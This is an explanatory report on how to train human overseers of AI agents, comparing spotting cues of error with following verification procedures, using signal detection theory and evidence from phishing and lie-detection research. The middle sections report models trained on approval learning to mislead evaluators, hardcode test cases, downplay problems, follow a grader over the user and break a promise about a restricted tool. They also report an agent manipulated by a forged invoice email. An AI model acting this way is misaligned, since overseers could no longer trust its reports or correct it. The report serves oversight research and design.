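# Teaching human overseers of AI to follow verification procedures instead of looking for cues of error

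## What does the overseer of an AI agent have to catch, and what can be taught?

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks what an AI system produces or does and has the power to stop or correct it. Laws such as the EU AI Act require it for high-risk systems. Oversight has become harder with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. The overseer is the person who must approve, reject or correct an agent's action or output. Often this is someone hired for other work, such as a programmer or an accounts clerk, who hands a task to an agent and must then get the job done and oversee the agent at the same time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts this double role among the main difficulties of oversight.

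An employer can train overseers to recognise signs of error, such as clumsy wording, or to carry out set checks however the output looks. Few studies compare the two directly, and most of the evidence comes from similar work, such as drug checks in hospitals and code review in software firms.

### What overseers do in 2026

The most visible part of the job is approving single actions. An agent stops mid-task to ask whether it may run a command or open a file, and the person allows it or refuses. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026),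 users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. The 97% alone is little evidence of careless review, since most prompts concern safe, routine commands.

Fewer of these requests now reach a person. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make an automated check the default on its individual and team plans. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, allows the safe ones and blocks the rest. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research systems and five commercial agents, found much the same choice across the market, between constant requests and an AI guardrail that users cannot always control.

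Overseers focus more on reviewing an agent's finished work than on watching it run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits before the agent started, planned with it, and reviewed the result. They talked most about the review and rarely watched the agent run. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) includes waiting as a separate stage in its model of supervision, because some developers do other things while the agent works.

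Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This matters because a harmful action, such as reading a file of passwords, may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

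People also score or compare a model's outputs for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that people rate highly. A rater who accepts a bad answer can therefore make the model more likely to produce others like it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that everyday approvals can have the same effect wherever developers count an approval as a success.

Nearly all of this describes programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up almost half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface, while finance made up a few percent at most. About 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but a payment to the wrong account can easily be among them.

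### A request to change bank details

For example, a company might use an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent receives an email in the name of a long-standing supplier, which says the supplier has changed banks and includes an invoice for £38,000 due on Friday. The agent prepares to replace the bank details on the supplier's record and pay the invoice, and asks an accounts clerk to approve both actions. Its summary states that the invoice matches a purchase order and that the new details appear on the supplier's letterhead, but these statements could both be true even if the new account belongs to a thief.

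This fraud predates AI agents. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3, put 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which criminals use email to pose as a trusted contact, at $3 billion. The agent adds a confident recommendation between the forged email and the person who pays. SecureFlag, a security training firm, describes almost this case, in which a manager trusts the agent's explanation of a poisoned invoice and never verifies the bank details independently. OWASP, a software security foundation, lists the abuse of users' trust to get unsafe approvals among the ten main risks of agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* reproduces the list.

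The request could also be wrong without a criminal being involved. The agent may have matched a genuine email to the wrong supplier, or prepared to pay an invoice that the company settled last month. Or the clerk may have asked it only to file invoices, so paying one goes beyond the task. Developers often encounter similar mistakes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task and 51% because it changed more than they had requested, compared with 34% over a risky or destructive command.

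A cue is a feature of the output itself that a person takes as a sign of error. A clerk who has learned cues reads the email and the agent's summary for signs such as an oddly urgent tone, a change in the invoice's formatting, or a phrase this supplier might not use, like "kindly do the needful". The clerk approves if nothing seems wrong.

A verification procedure is a set of steps that a person carries out whether or not the output looks suspicious. For every change of bank details, a clerk who has learned such a procedure looks up the contract to see which account it names and who may change it. The clerk then rings the supplier on the number already on file, ignoring any number in the email, and asks a colleague for a second approval.

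An overseer who looks for cues of error examines material that the fraudster and the agent supplied. Procedures are attractive because they can bring in a fact that neither of them controls, as when a clerk phones the supplier to check its bank account. But procedures can also miss errors. That call will not reveal that the company has already paid the invoice, and a clerk who asks only whether all is well has completed the step without testing anything.

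Left to themselves, overseers rely heavily on cues, including cues that nothing is wrong. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took an unusually long run as a hint that the agent had gone off track, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people mistook fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for accuracy. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 64% of respondents said they look harder when a request is unexpected, and 77% when it involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. The second habit is closer to a procedure, because the type of action triggers it, however polished the request is.

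Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two errors that result from it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction, as when the clerk makes a payment because the agent wrongly recommended it. In an omission error, the person misses a problem that the aid did not report, as when the clerk never looks for an earlier payment because the agent's summary doesn't mention the one made last month.

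### Skill and suspicion

Counting the errors that people catch is not enough to show whether training has worked, because the count depends both on how well they tell bad outputs from good ones and on how much suspicion they need before rejecting an output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a framework for oversight. The theory separates the two, calling the first sensitivity and the second the criterion.

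A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad. An overseer rejects 60% of the bad ones (the hit rate) and 5% of the good ones (the false-alarm rate). The overseer therefore catches 12 bad actions, misses 8 and wrongly rejects 49 good ones. About four in five rejections are wrong because good actions outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. Accuracy is a misleading score here because it ranks this overseer, who judges 94.3% of the actions correctly, below a colleague who approves all 1,000 unread and scores 98%.

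The standard measure of sensitivity is d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For this overseer, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, so d' is about 1.9. A person who could not tell good from bad at all would reject both at the same rate and have a d' of zero.

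If the overseer becomes more suspicious but no more skilled, d' stays at 1.9. A hit rate of 80% then requires z(F) = 0.84 − 1.90 = −1.06, or a false-alarm rate of about 14.5%. The overseer catches four more bad actions and flags 93 more good ones. A more skilled overseer would reach 80% without the extra false alarms.

| Illustrative overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Bad actions caught (of 20) | Good actions flagged (of 980) |
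|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 12 | 49 |
| More suspicious, same skill | 80% | 14.5% | 1.9 | 16 | 142 |
| More skilled | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 16 | 49 |

More suspicion may still be the right choice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. It gives a formula for the best criterion, based on the odds of a bad action and the harm from each kind of mistake. With the figures above, the starting overseer's criterion is best if a correct decision on a bad action is worth about 13 times as much as a correct decision on a good one, and the suspicious overseer's is best if it is worth about 40 times as much. A ratio of 40 is plausible when £38,000 is at stake on one side and a short delay on the other. But a manager can make staff more suspicious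 by telling them to refuse more often, and this leaves them no better at telling a forged request from a real one.

The starting figures are close to measured ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, including purchases. The 34 who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and allowed 94.1% of those it required, a d' of about 1.8. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task, a far higher share than in working life, so nearly nine in ten refusals were correct. How often people allowed an action that went beyond the task also varied widely from one action to another. Thirty of the 34 let the agent telephone the airport when the task had not called for it, but only seven let it announce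 publicly that they were travelling.

Anthropic got a much lower hit rate from 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it put a plainly dangerous command in one permission prompt, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The result calls for caution because Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and because the testers had no project of their own at risk. A bigger problem is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Without one, it is unclear whether they could not recognise a dangerous command or had just stopped being suspicious.

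An overseer who rejects nearly every flawed recommendation may also be rejecting most of the sound ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers. Each recommendation came with the recommender's account of its own checks, and the study varied how detailed that account was. The models rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations at every level of detail. But in the most susceptible model, the share of sound recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer. A test made up only of flawed recommendations would have missed this problem, because that model would have scored at least 99% at every level of detail. People may not react in the same way.

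### What a fair comparison would ask

A course that shows clerks twenty forged invoices may make them better at telling forged invoices from real ones, or it may only make them warier, and they will catch more forgeries afterwards in both cases. Knowing about a danger may not even make people warier. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

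Teaching cues helps overseers catch more bad actions at the same rate of false alarms only if the cues appear more often in bad outputs than in good ones and overseers can spot them. Teaching a procedure helps only if overseers carry out the steps and the steps give a different result when the action is bad. The question is which kind of teaching helps more, and how much time each takes.

Many real programmes teach both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight, treats monitoring as a search for cues and makes the ability to detect them a condition of success. Mitchell and colleagues recommend lessons in telling fluent output from correct output, and a rule that an agent may not take a consequential step until someone has explicitly verified it. How a programme combines the two makes a large difference. Suppose the clerk rings the supplier only when something looks odd, and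 suppose, generously, that a call always settles the matter. In the illustrative figures, the clerk then makes 61 calls, clears the 49 good actions and stops the 12 bad ones. The other 8 bad actions go through because they looked fine. Under the same assumption, checking every action would stop all 20 bad ones but take 1,000 calls.

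## Why do cues of error fail once a model is trained on human approval?

In the example of the clerk's phone calls, 8 of the 20 bad actions went through because they looked fine. If developers train the agent on people's approvals, that number can rise even if the clerk reads just as carefully and the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

### How training removes cues

In RLHF, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate people's ratings, because paying people to judge every output would cost too much. The main model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

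If raters reject answers that contradict themselves, training makes self-contradictory wrong answers rarer but does not discourage consistent ones, which raters score well. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the raters approve.

Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a rater rejects every answer that contains a contradiction and approves the rest. At first, 200 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones contain a contradiction. Training then removes nine in ten of the contradictions but corrects none of the answers.

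| Illustrative rater | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 300) | 200 | 20 |
| Right answers rejected (of 700) | 40 | 4 |
| Answers approved (of 1,000) | 760 | 976 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| d' | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Approval rises from 76% to 98%, although the model is no more accurate. A manager who looked only at the rejected answers would notice no change, because five in six of them are still wrong. But the answers without a contradiction, which used to be wrong much less often than the average answer, are now wrong almost as often as the average.

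The failure of these cues is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is the target. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) applies this law by distinguishing whether an output is correct, whether people judge it correct, and how the reward model scores it. Raters in a hurry miss subtle errors and tend to approve assertive or long answers. A reward model that imitates them picks up the same weaknesses, which the main model can then exploit to gain reward.

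The model can also gain reward by getting more answers right, which the example left out. Which of these happens depends on whether right answers earn more reward than wrong ones, and on whether the model can find the right ones.

Training on approval changes how answers look. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook on the method, presents style as the most compelling way to understand its effect. The book's example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without such training, completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida and a senator who later lost to Obama. A model with the training gave the name in one tidy sentence. A reader who took rambling as a sign of unreliability would get no warning from the second model, even if it got the name wrong.

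### What happened to the raters

Wen and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading people. They tested two models before and after RLHF, one on questions about long passages and the other on programming problems. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the question-answering task. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with 10 minutes for each, and could write tests and run the code. In both groups, the researchers had already dropped people who did badly in a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model. The researchers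 paid evaluators more for correct judgments and did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general user preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
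| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems cannot explain the rise.

Greater leniency alone would not explain the added misses, because the evaluators' overall error rate also rose. About half the answers to the questions were right, so leniency should have prevented roughly as many false alarms as it added misses. With the reward model built for the task, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

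The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. On the questions, they used the full 3 minutes both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after training, so the result was not due to just a few gullible people.

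The evaluators' comments show which cues of error disappeared after training. Before training, the model might start by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, which made the error easy to see. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Both versions made up evidence, but the evaluators found the trained model's more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

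In code, the students often looked first for lines that might fail in unusual cases, such as one that reads past the end of a list. The trained model wrote fewer such lines. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small, separate functions.

To check that rewarding human approval was the cause, Wen and colleagues trained versions of the models on correctness, rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test in the benchmark. These versions became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose far less. On questions, training did not reward better arguments, and evaluators often chose "unsure". On code, the students became more confident and better calibrated.

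### Training also beat simple tests

The students who judged the programs already had a habit close to following a procedure, so this does not by itself show that overseers should give up cues and follow one. In a pilot, they often relied on tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program, all with simple inputs. They also looked for familiar faults in the code and put more effort into testing when the code was hard to read, so their habit was not a fixed procedure.

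After training, the model's wrong programs often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Before training, a wrong program typically failed an evaluator's first test, but afterwards some passed all three to five. One passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all four of the evaluator's, and the evaluator declared it correct with complete confidence. In another case, the program from before training passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and the one from after training passed 32.6%. An evaluator rejected the earlier program because its clear structure revealed a missing condition, but the later one passed three evaluator-written tests and was accepted.

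Cues of error fail because the model was rewarded for passing simple tests like the ones evaluators use. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with an evaluator's judgment almost as well as two evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The model never saw the tests that the evaluators later wrote, but they were similar enough to the benchmark tests for the training to carry over.

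Suppose a wrong program has an independent 40% chance of passing each simple test. It passes three tests about 6% of the time (0.4³), so three tests catch about 94% of wrong programs. If training raises the chance of passing each test to 95%, about 86% of wrong programs pass all three. Adding a fourth test of the same kind only lowers that to 81%. A test with a large or unusual input could catch many more, because training has not rewarded the model for passing it.

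A predictable procedure could fail in a similar way. A clerk might always check that an invoice matches an open purchase order. If developers trained the agent on the clerk's approvals, it might learn to cite any open order for the right amount, even one for a different delivery. Calling the supplier is harder to exploit in this way because the answer comes from the supplier rather than the agent.

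Newer models exploit predictable tests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding test cases and downplaying problems among the things current systems routinely do to score well. A model that hardcodes test cases writes a program that returns the expected results without solving the problem. Downplaying problems would mislead an overseer who relies on the agent's own report.

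### A dispute over the training

The size of the effect on the questions is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the study and found that neither reward model for the questions was given the passage. The reward models could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check whether it was true. The main model was given only the first few hundred words of a passage several thousand words long, which in 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer.

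A model in this position can do little better than guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, and its accuracy fell slightly while its reward rose. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They repeated only the version with general user preferences, and did not test whether people found the new model's wrong answers more convincing.

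Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check a long source. But the original paper did not mention these restrictions and presented the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval can give models an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

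The results for code are less affected. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, which could account for some of the loss of readability. But the reward came from running the programs, so it contained some information about correctness. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the code experiment.

The increase from 41.0% to 65.1% is therefore a poor guide to how often people miss errors from current models. But the dispute helps show when cues are likely to fail. When the reward model saw the full passage, a model could earn approval by being right, and it became more accurate. When the reward model didn't see the passage, almost the only way to earn reward was to sound right. A clerk who approves payments after reading only the agent's summary rewards the agent in the same way.

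### Explanations and persuasion

Later experiments tested how well people judge models' explanations, without repeating the training. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and the AI was right half the time. There were 25 people for each form of explanation.

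People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones (the latter calculated from the published figures). Adding an argument for the answer raised these rates to 75% and 58%. Showing arguments on both sides gave rates of 68% and 47%, and was the only format that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments on both sides really helped people tell right from wrong, but people who saw the model's full reasoning were just as accurate overall (60.4%). They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with a d' a little over 0.5, compared with 0.2 for people who saw only the answer. But they were more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, accepting about 55% of the wrong ones. The groups were so small that none of these differences is very secure. The safest reading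 is that a one-sided explanation makes people more willing to approve answers, whether or not it improves their judgment.

Tone can have the same effect. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people each to read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. The researchers had inserted an error into the reasoning in most cases. Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "without doubt", lowered the odds of a reader reporting an error by almost 40% compared with neutral wording. This estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so readers may have become less suspicious without becoming less able to spot errors. Their trust in the model and agreement with it hardly changed, so asking overseers how much they trust an agent would not reveal the problem.

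Explanations can also be written to mislead. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports a study of more than 200 people in which persuasive but misleading explanations kept trust high even when the AI's prediction was wrong.

Large current models are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 19,000 conversations, most about British political issues. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although most of the effect had faded months later. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages.

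The number of claims seems to have mattered more for persuasion than their truth. At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

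A clerk is better placed than these listeners, who were talking about politics and had no contract or payment record to check. The models had also been told to persuade. But an agent can easily fill a summary with reasons to approve a payment, and a clerk who takes the number of reasons as a sign of quality may be judging the summary much as the listeners judged what they heard.

### Models that follow the grader

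The mechanism described so far works gradually, as training makes some kinds of output rarer. A model might also adapt to what it believes about the people or systems that judge it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

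They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents about coding style. One copy read that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user, prefers the ordinary way. The other copy read the reverse. If, for instance, the first copy then uses the compact form in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the 50-point gap measures how far the model follows the grader over the user. This gap grew as training went on, while gaps between authorities that did not include a grader stayed small.

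The measure also gave the expected result on a model whose habits the researchers knew. The gap was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to game its rewards, compared with 33 for the original.

The same method changed how honest o3 was. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The late version's beliefs about what graders reward affected whether it kept the promise much more than the early version's did. In a separate example, a late version was asked for a random odd number, but a stray note mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

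None of these experiments involved human overseers, and the versions tested were unfinished. But the results suggest that a fixed list of cues or shallow checks could fail in a second way. A model that learns what its reviewers look for, from documents or from its instructions, may be able to avoid those cues or pass those checks without further training on the reviewers' approvals. The reasoning that models write out before they act is also becoming a less reliable sign, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

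### Errors that still carry cues

Training on approval can only remove cues that affect approval. An agent that matches a genuine email to the wrong supplier may leave two different company numbers side by side in its summary. If raters never noticed such mismatches, training did not reward the agent for hiding them, and a clerk who knows to compare the numbers can catch the mistake.

People catch many errors that no training has disguised. In Park and colleagues' study of moral reasoning, readers reported an error in 69% of cases with an added contradiction and 66% of cases with an invented detail. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound cases, which gives a d' of about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details.

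Readers did much worse when the researchers had removed an important step, noticing only 39% of these cases (d' of about 0.75). A missing step leaves little on the page to notice. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the unedited model reasoning that Park and colleagues examined. The invoice summary that doesn't mention last month's payment has this fault.

Domain experts also catch some errors and miss others. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos, planted errors among the system's ratings. The experts caught 44% of them and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d' of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. Even after spotting a problem, they seldom changed their own scores.

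Planted errors may be easier or harder to see than natural ones, but the results from Wen and colleagues support the same conclusion. The students rejected about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before it was trained on human approval, and just over half of those it wrote afterward. Reading the code and running a few simple tests had become less effective but was still useful.

How long a cue stays useful depends partly on whether the developer trains the agent on the overseers' decisions. If a company teaches its clerks a new cue and the developer later trains on their approvals, the lesson will help remove the cue from the agent's actions. To find out whether this has happened, the company would need to verify a random sample of the actions that clerks approved. Checking only the rejected actions would not reveal it, as in the example of the contradictory answers.

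## When has training people to spot cues worked, and when has it failed?

A company can find out whether a cue still works by verifying a random sample of approved actions, but this doesn't measure how well its clerks can learn to use a cue. Researchers have tested cue training in several other kinds of work, from airport security to lie detection. The results range from large gains in sensitivity to no gain.

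Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer an account that fits much of this range. Kahneman had studied the errors of intuitive judgement and Klein had studied experts whose intuition serves them well, but they agreed that trustworthy intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be predictable enough that certain cues regularly go with certain outcomes. People must also have the opportunity to learn these regularities through practice, with prompt feedback on whether each judgement was right. Feeling sure is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

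### Airport X-ray screening

Airport screeners check X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs. Much of their training is practice with such images on a computer program that adapts to each person's level. At two airports, screeners practised for about 20 minutes a week, and researchers tested them at the start, after three months and after six. Detection improved greatly, especially for improvised explosive devices. At first the screeners missed these much more often than guns, but after several months they detected both equally well. They also got better at detecting threat items they hadn't practised on.

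Schwaninger and Hofer (2004) used signal detection theory to measure the effect of such practice and found large increases in detection. Annual test scores from 5,717 screeners also improved strongly over four years.

Screening meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. An X-ray image shows an object's shape and density, which a smuggler can only partly disguise. A screener may work for years without meeting a real bomb, but the right answer to every practice image is known, so the computer can give it immediately. These results come from image tests, however, and detection may be worse in a real queue, where hardly any bags contain a threat and passengers are waiting.

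### Lie detection

People are bad at telling lies from truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had judged whether others were lying, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Their average d' was only 0.24, compared with about 1.8 for the people who supervised an agent's simulated day in Yan's experiment.

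In studies where people caught more of the lies, they usually recognised fewer of the truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that these differences come largely from how suspicious people were, and much less from how skilled they were. The 2,842 people in their data with professional experience of detecting deception did no better than the rest.

Most cues to lying are very weak. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite an analysis of 88 behaviours in which liars and truth-tellers overlapped by 96% on the typical behaviour. Research has not supported the common belief that liars look away.

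Training people to detect lies helps a little. Across 30 controlled experiments, it raised accuracy by an average of a third of a standard deviation, or roughly four percentage points on a test of 20 statements. In the eleven experiments that scored lies and truths separately, trained people recognised more lies than untrained people and about as many truths. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have mistaken more truths for lies, so they probably also got better at telling the two apart. But the results varied widely, and the average effect was about half as large in unpublished experiments as in published ones.

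Lie-detection lessons about what people say, such as how detailed their account is, had more than twice the effect of lessons about gestures and tone of voice. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues taught people to read very brief facial expressions and found no improvement in lie detection, though each participant judged only five videos.

Training can change people's judgements even when it teaches nothing useful. In *Training to detect what?*, Masip, Alonso and colleagues (2009) gave people sham training with cues that do not separate lies from truth. People taught "signs of lying" then called more statements lies, and those taught "signs of truth" called fewer statements lies. Both groups also became more confident, while an untrained group's judgements and confidence did not change. The trainees would probably have said that the course had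 helped them.

The best results came from teaching people to use fewer cues. Verschuere and colleagues asked people to judge statements only by how detailed they were. In one of their nine studies, interviewers questioned 44 people, 21 of whom were lying, rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10, and accepted as true any that scored six or more. This rule correctly classified 91% of the truthful accounts and 67% of the false ones, a d' of about 1.8. In another study, people who judged detail alone were right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people who also judged three other cues.

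The advantage of using a single cue shrank when other researchers repeated the comparison. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, tested 549 people and found 67% accuracy with the single cue and 64% with several. Without a fixed cut-off for the score, people who used the single cue did slightly worse than those who used several (62%). Telling people how to turn a cue into a decision may therefore matter as much as telling them which cue to use.

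Detail would be a poor cue to errors in an agent's work. It helped in these experiments because someone who has lived through an event can describe it more fully than someone making it up. Verschuere and colleagues warn that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible. A language model can easily add details, whether or not they are true.

### Phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, so spotting them is much like the clerk's task of spotting a forged request. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The theory, as *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) explains, is that people learn well right after making a mistake.

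Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested lessons on the warning signs of phishing in a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation in California. Staff received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups who clicked saw a lesson, which was either general or about the email they had just clicked on, and was presented as either a page to read or an exercise with questions.

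On average, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, as some fooled 1–2% of staff and others about 30%. Staff who had recently completed the organisation's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it many months earlier.

Few employees learned much from the lessons because few spent much time on them. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. In a typical month about 10% of staff clicked, so only about 24 in every 1,000 would have completed a lesson. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the programme as employers run it, but weaker evidence against teaching cues to people who pay attention.

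The results for people who finished a lesson are mixed. Among staff assigned to the exercises, those who completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who didn't. Among staff assigned to the pages, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Ho and colleagues see this contrast as some evidence that the exercises taught people something. If the lower odds only reflected careful people finishing more lessons, the pages should show the same benefit. This argument is not conclusive, because an exercise takes more effort to finish than a page, so the people who finish one may be unusually careful.

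Warning people may work as well as training them. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier trial with 14,000 employees in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but staff who were only warned about the consequences of failing again did just as well. Since the warning taught no cues, it probably helped by making staff more cautious.

The trial by Ho and colleagues cannot show whether staff got better at recognizing fake emails or just became more cautious, because it counted clicks on fake emails but not how often staff ignored genuine ones. An employee who stopped opening links in any email would have had a perfect score.

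Some training teaches people to slow down and question a message instead of checking it against a list of cues. *Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques* (Jensen, Dinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches among 355 students and staff at a US university. The mindfulness training taught people to choose where to direct their attention, consider the context of a message, and hold off judging it. Ten days later, the researchers sent everyone a mock phishing attack. People who had received the mindfulness training avoided it more often than those who had received another lesson in rules and cues.

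According to a University of Dayton white paper, about 24% of untrained people were fooled, compared with 11.8% after traditional training and 7.5% when mindfulness training was added. Among 355 people, the four-point gap between the two kinds of training is a difference of only a few clicks. Participants had also received regular guidance on rules before the study, so the mindfulness training was new to them, while the traditional training was more of what they already had.

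A larger experiment did measure sensitivity. In *Learning Not to Take the Bait*, Nguyen (2018) trained 453 undergraduates either to follow rules or to slow down and question messages, then asked them to sort genuine emails from phishing right after the training and again ten weeks later. The students who learned to slow down told the two apart better and were also more cautious, but their skill faded about as quickly as that of the students who learned rules.

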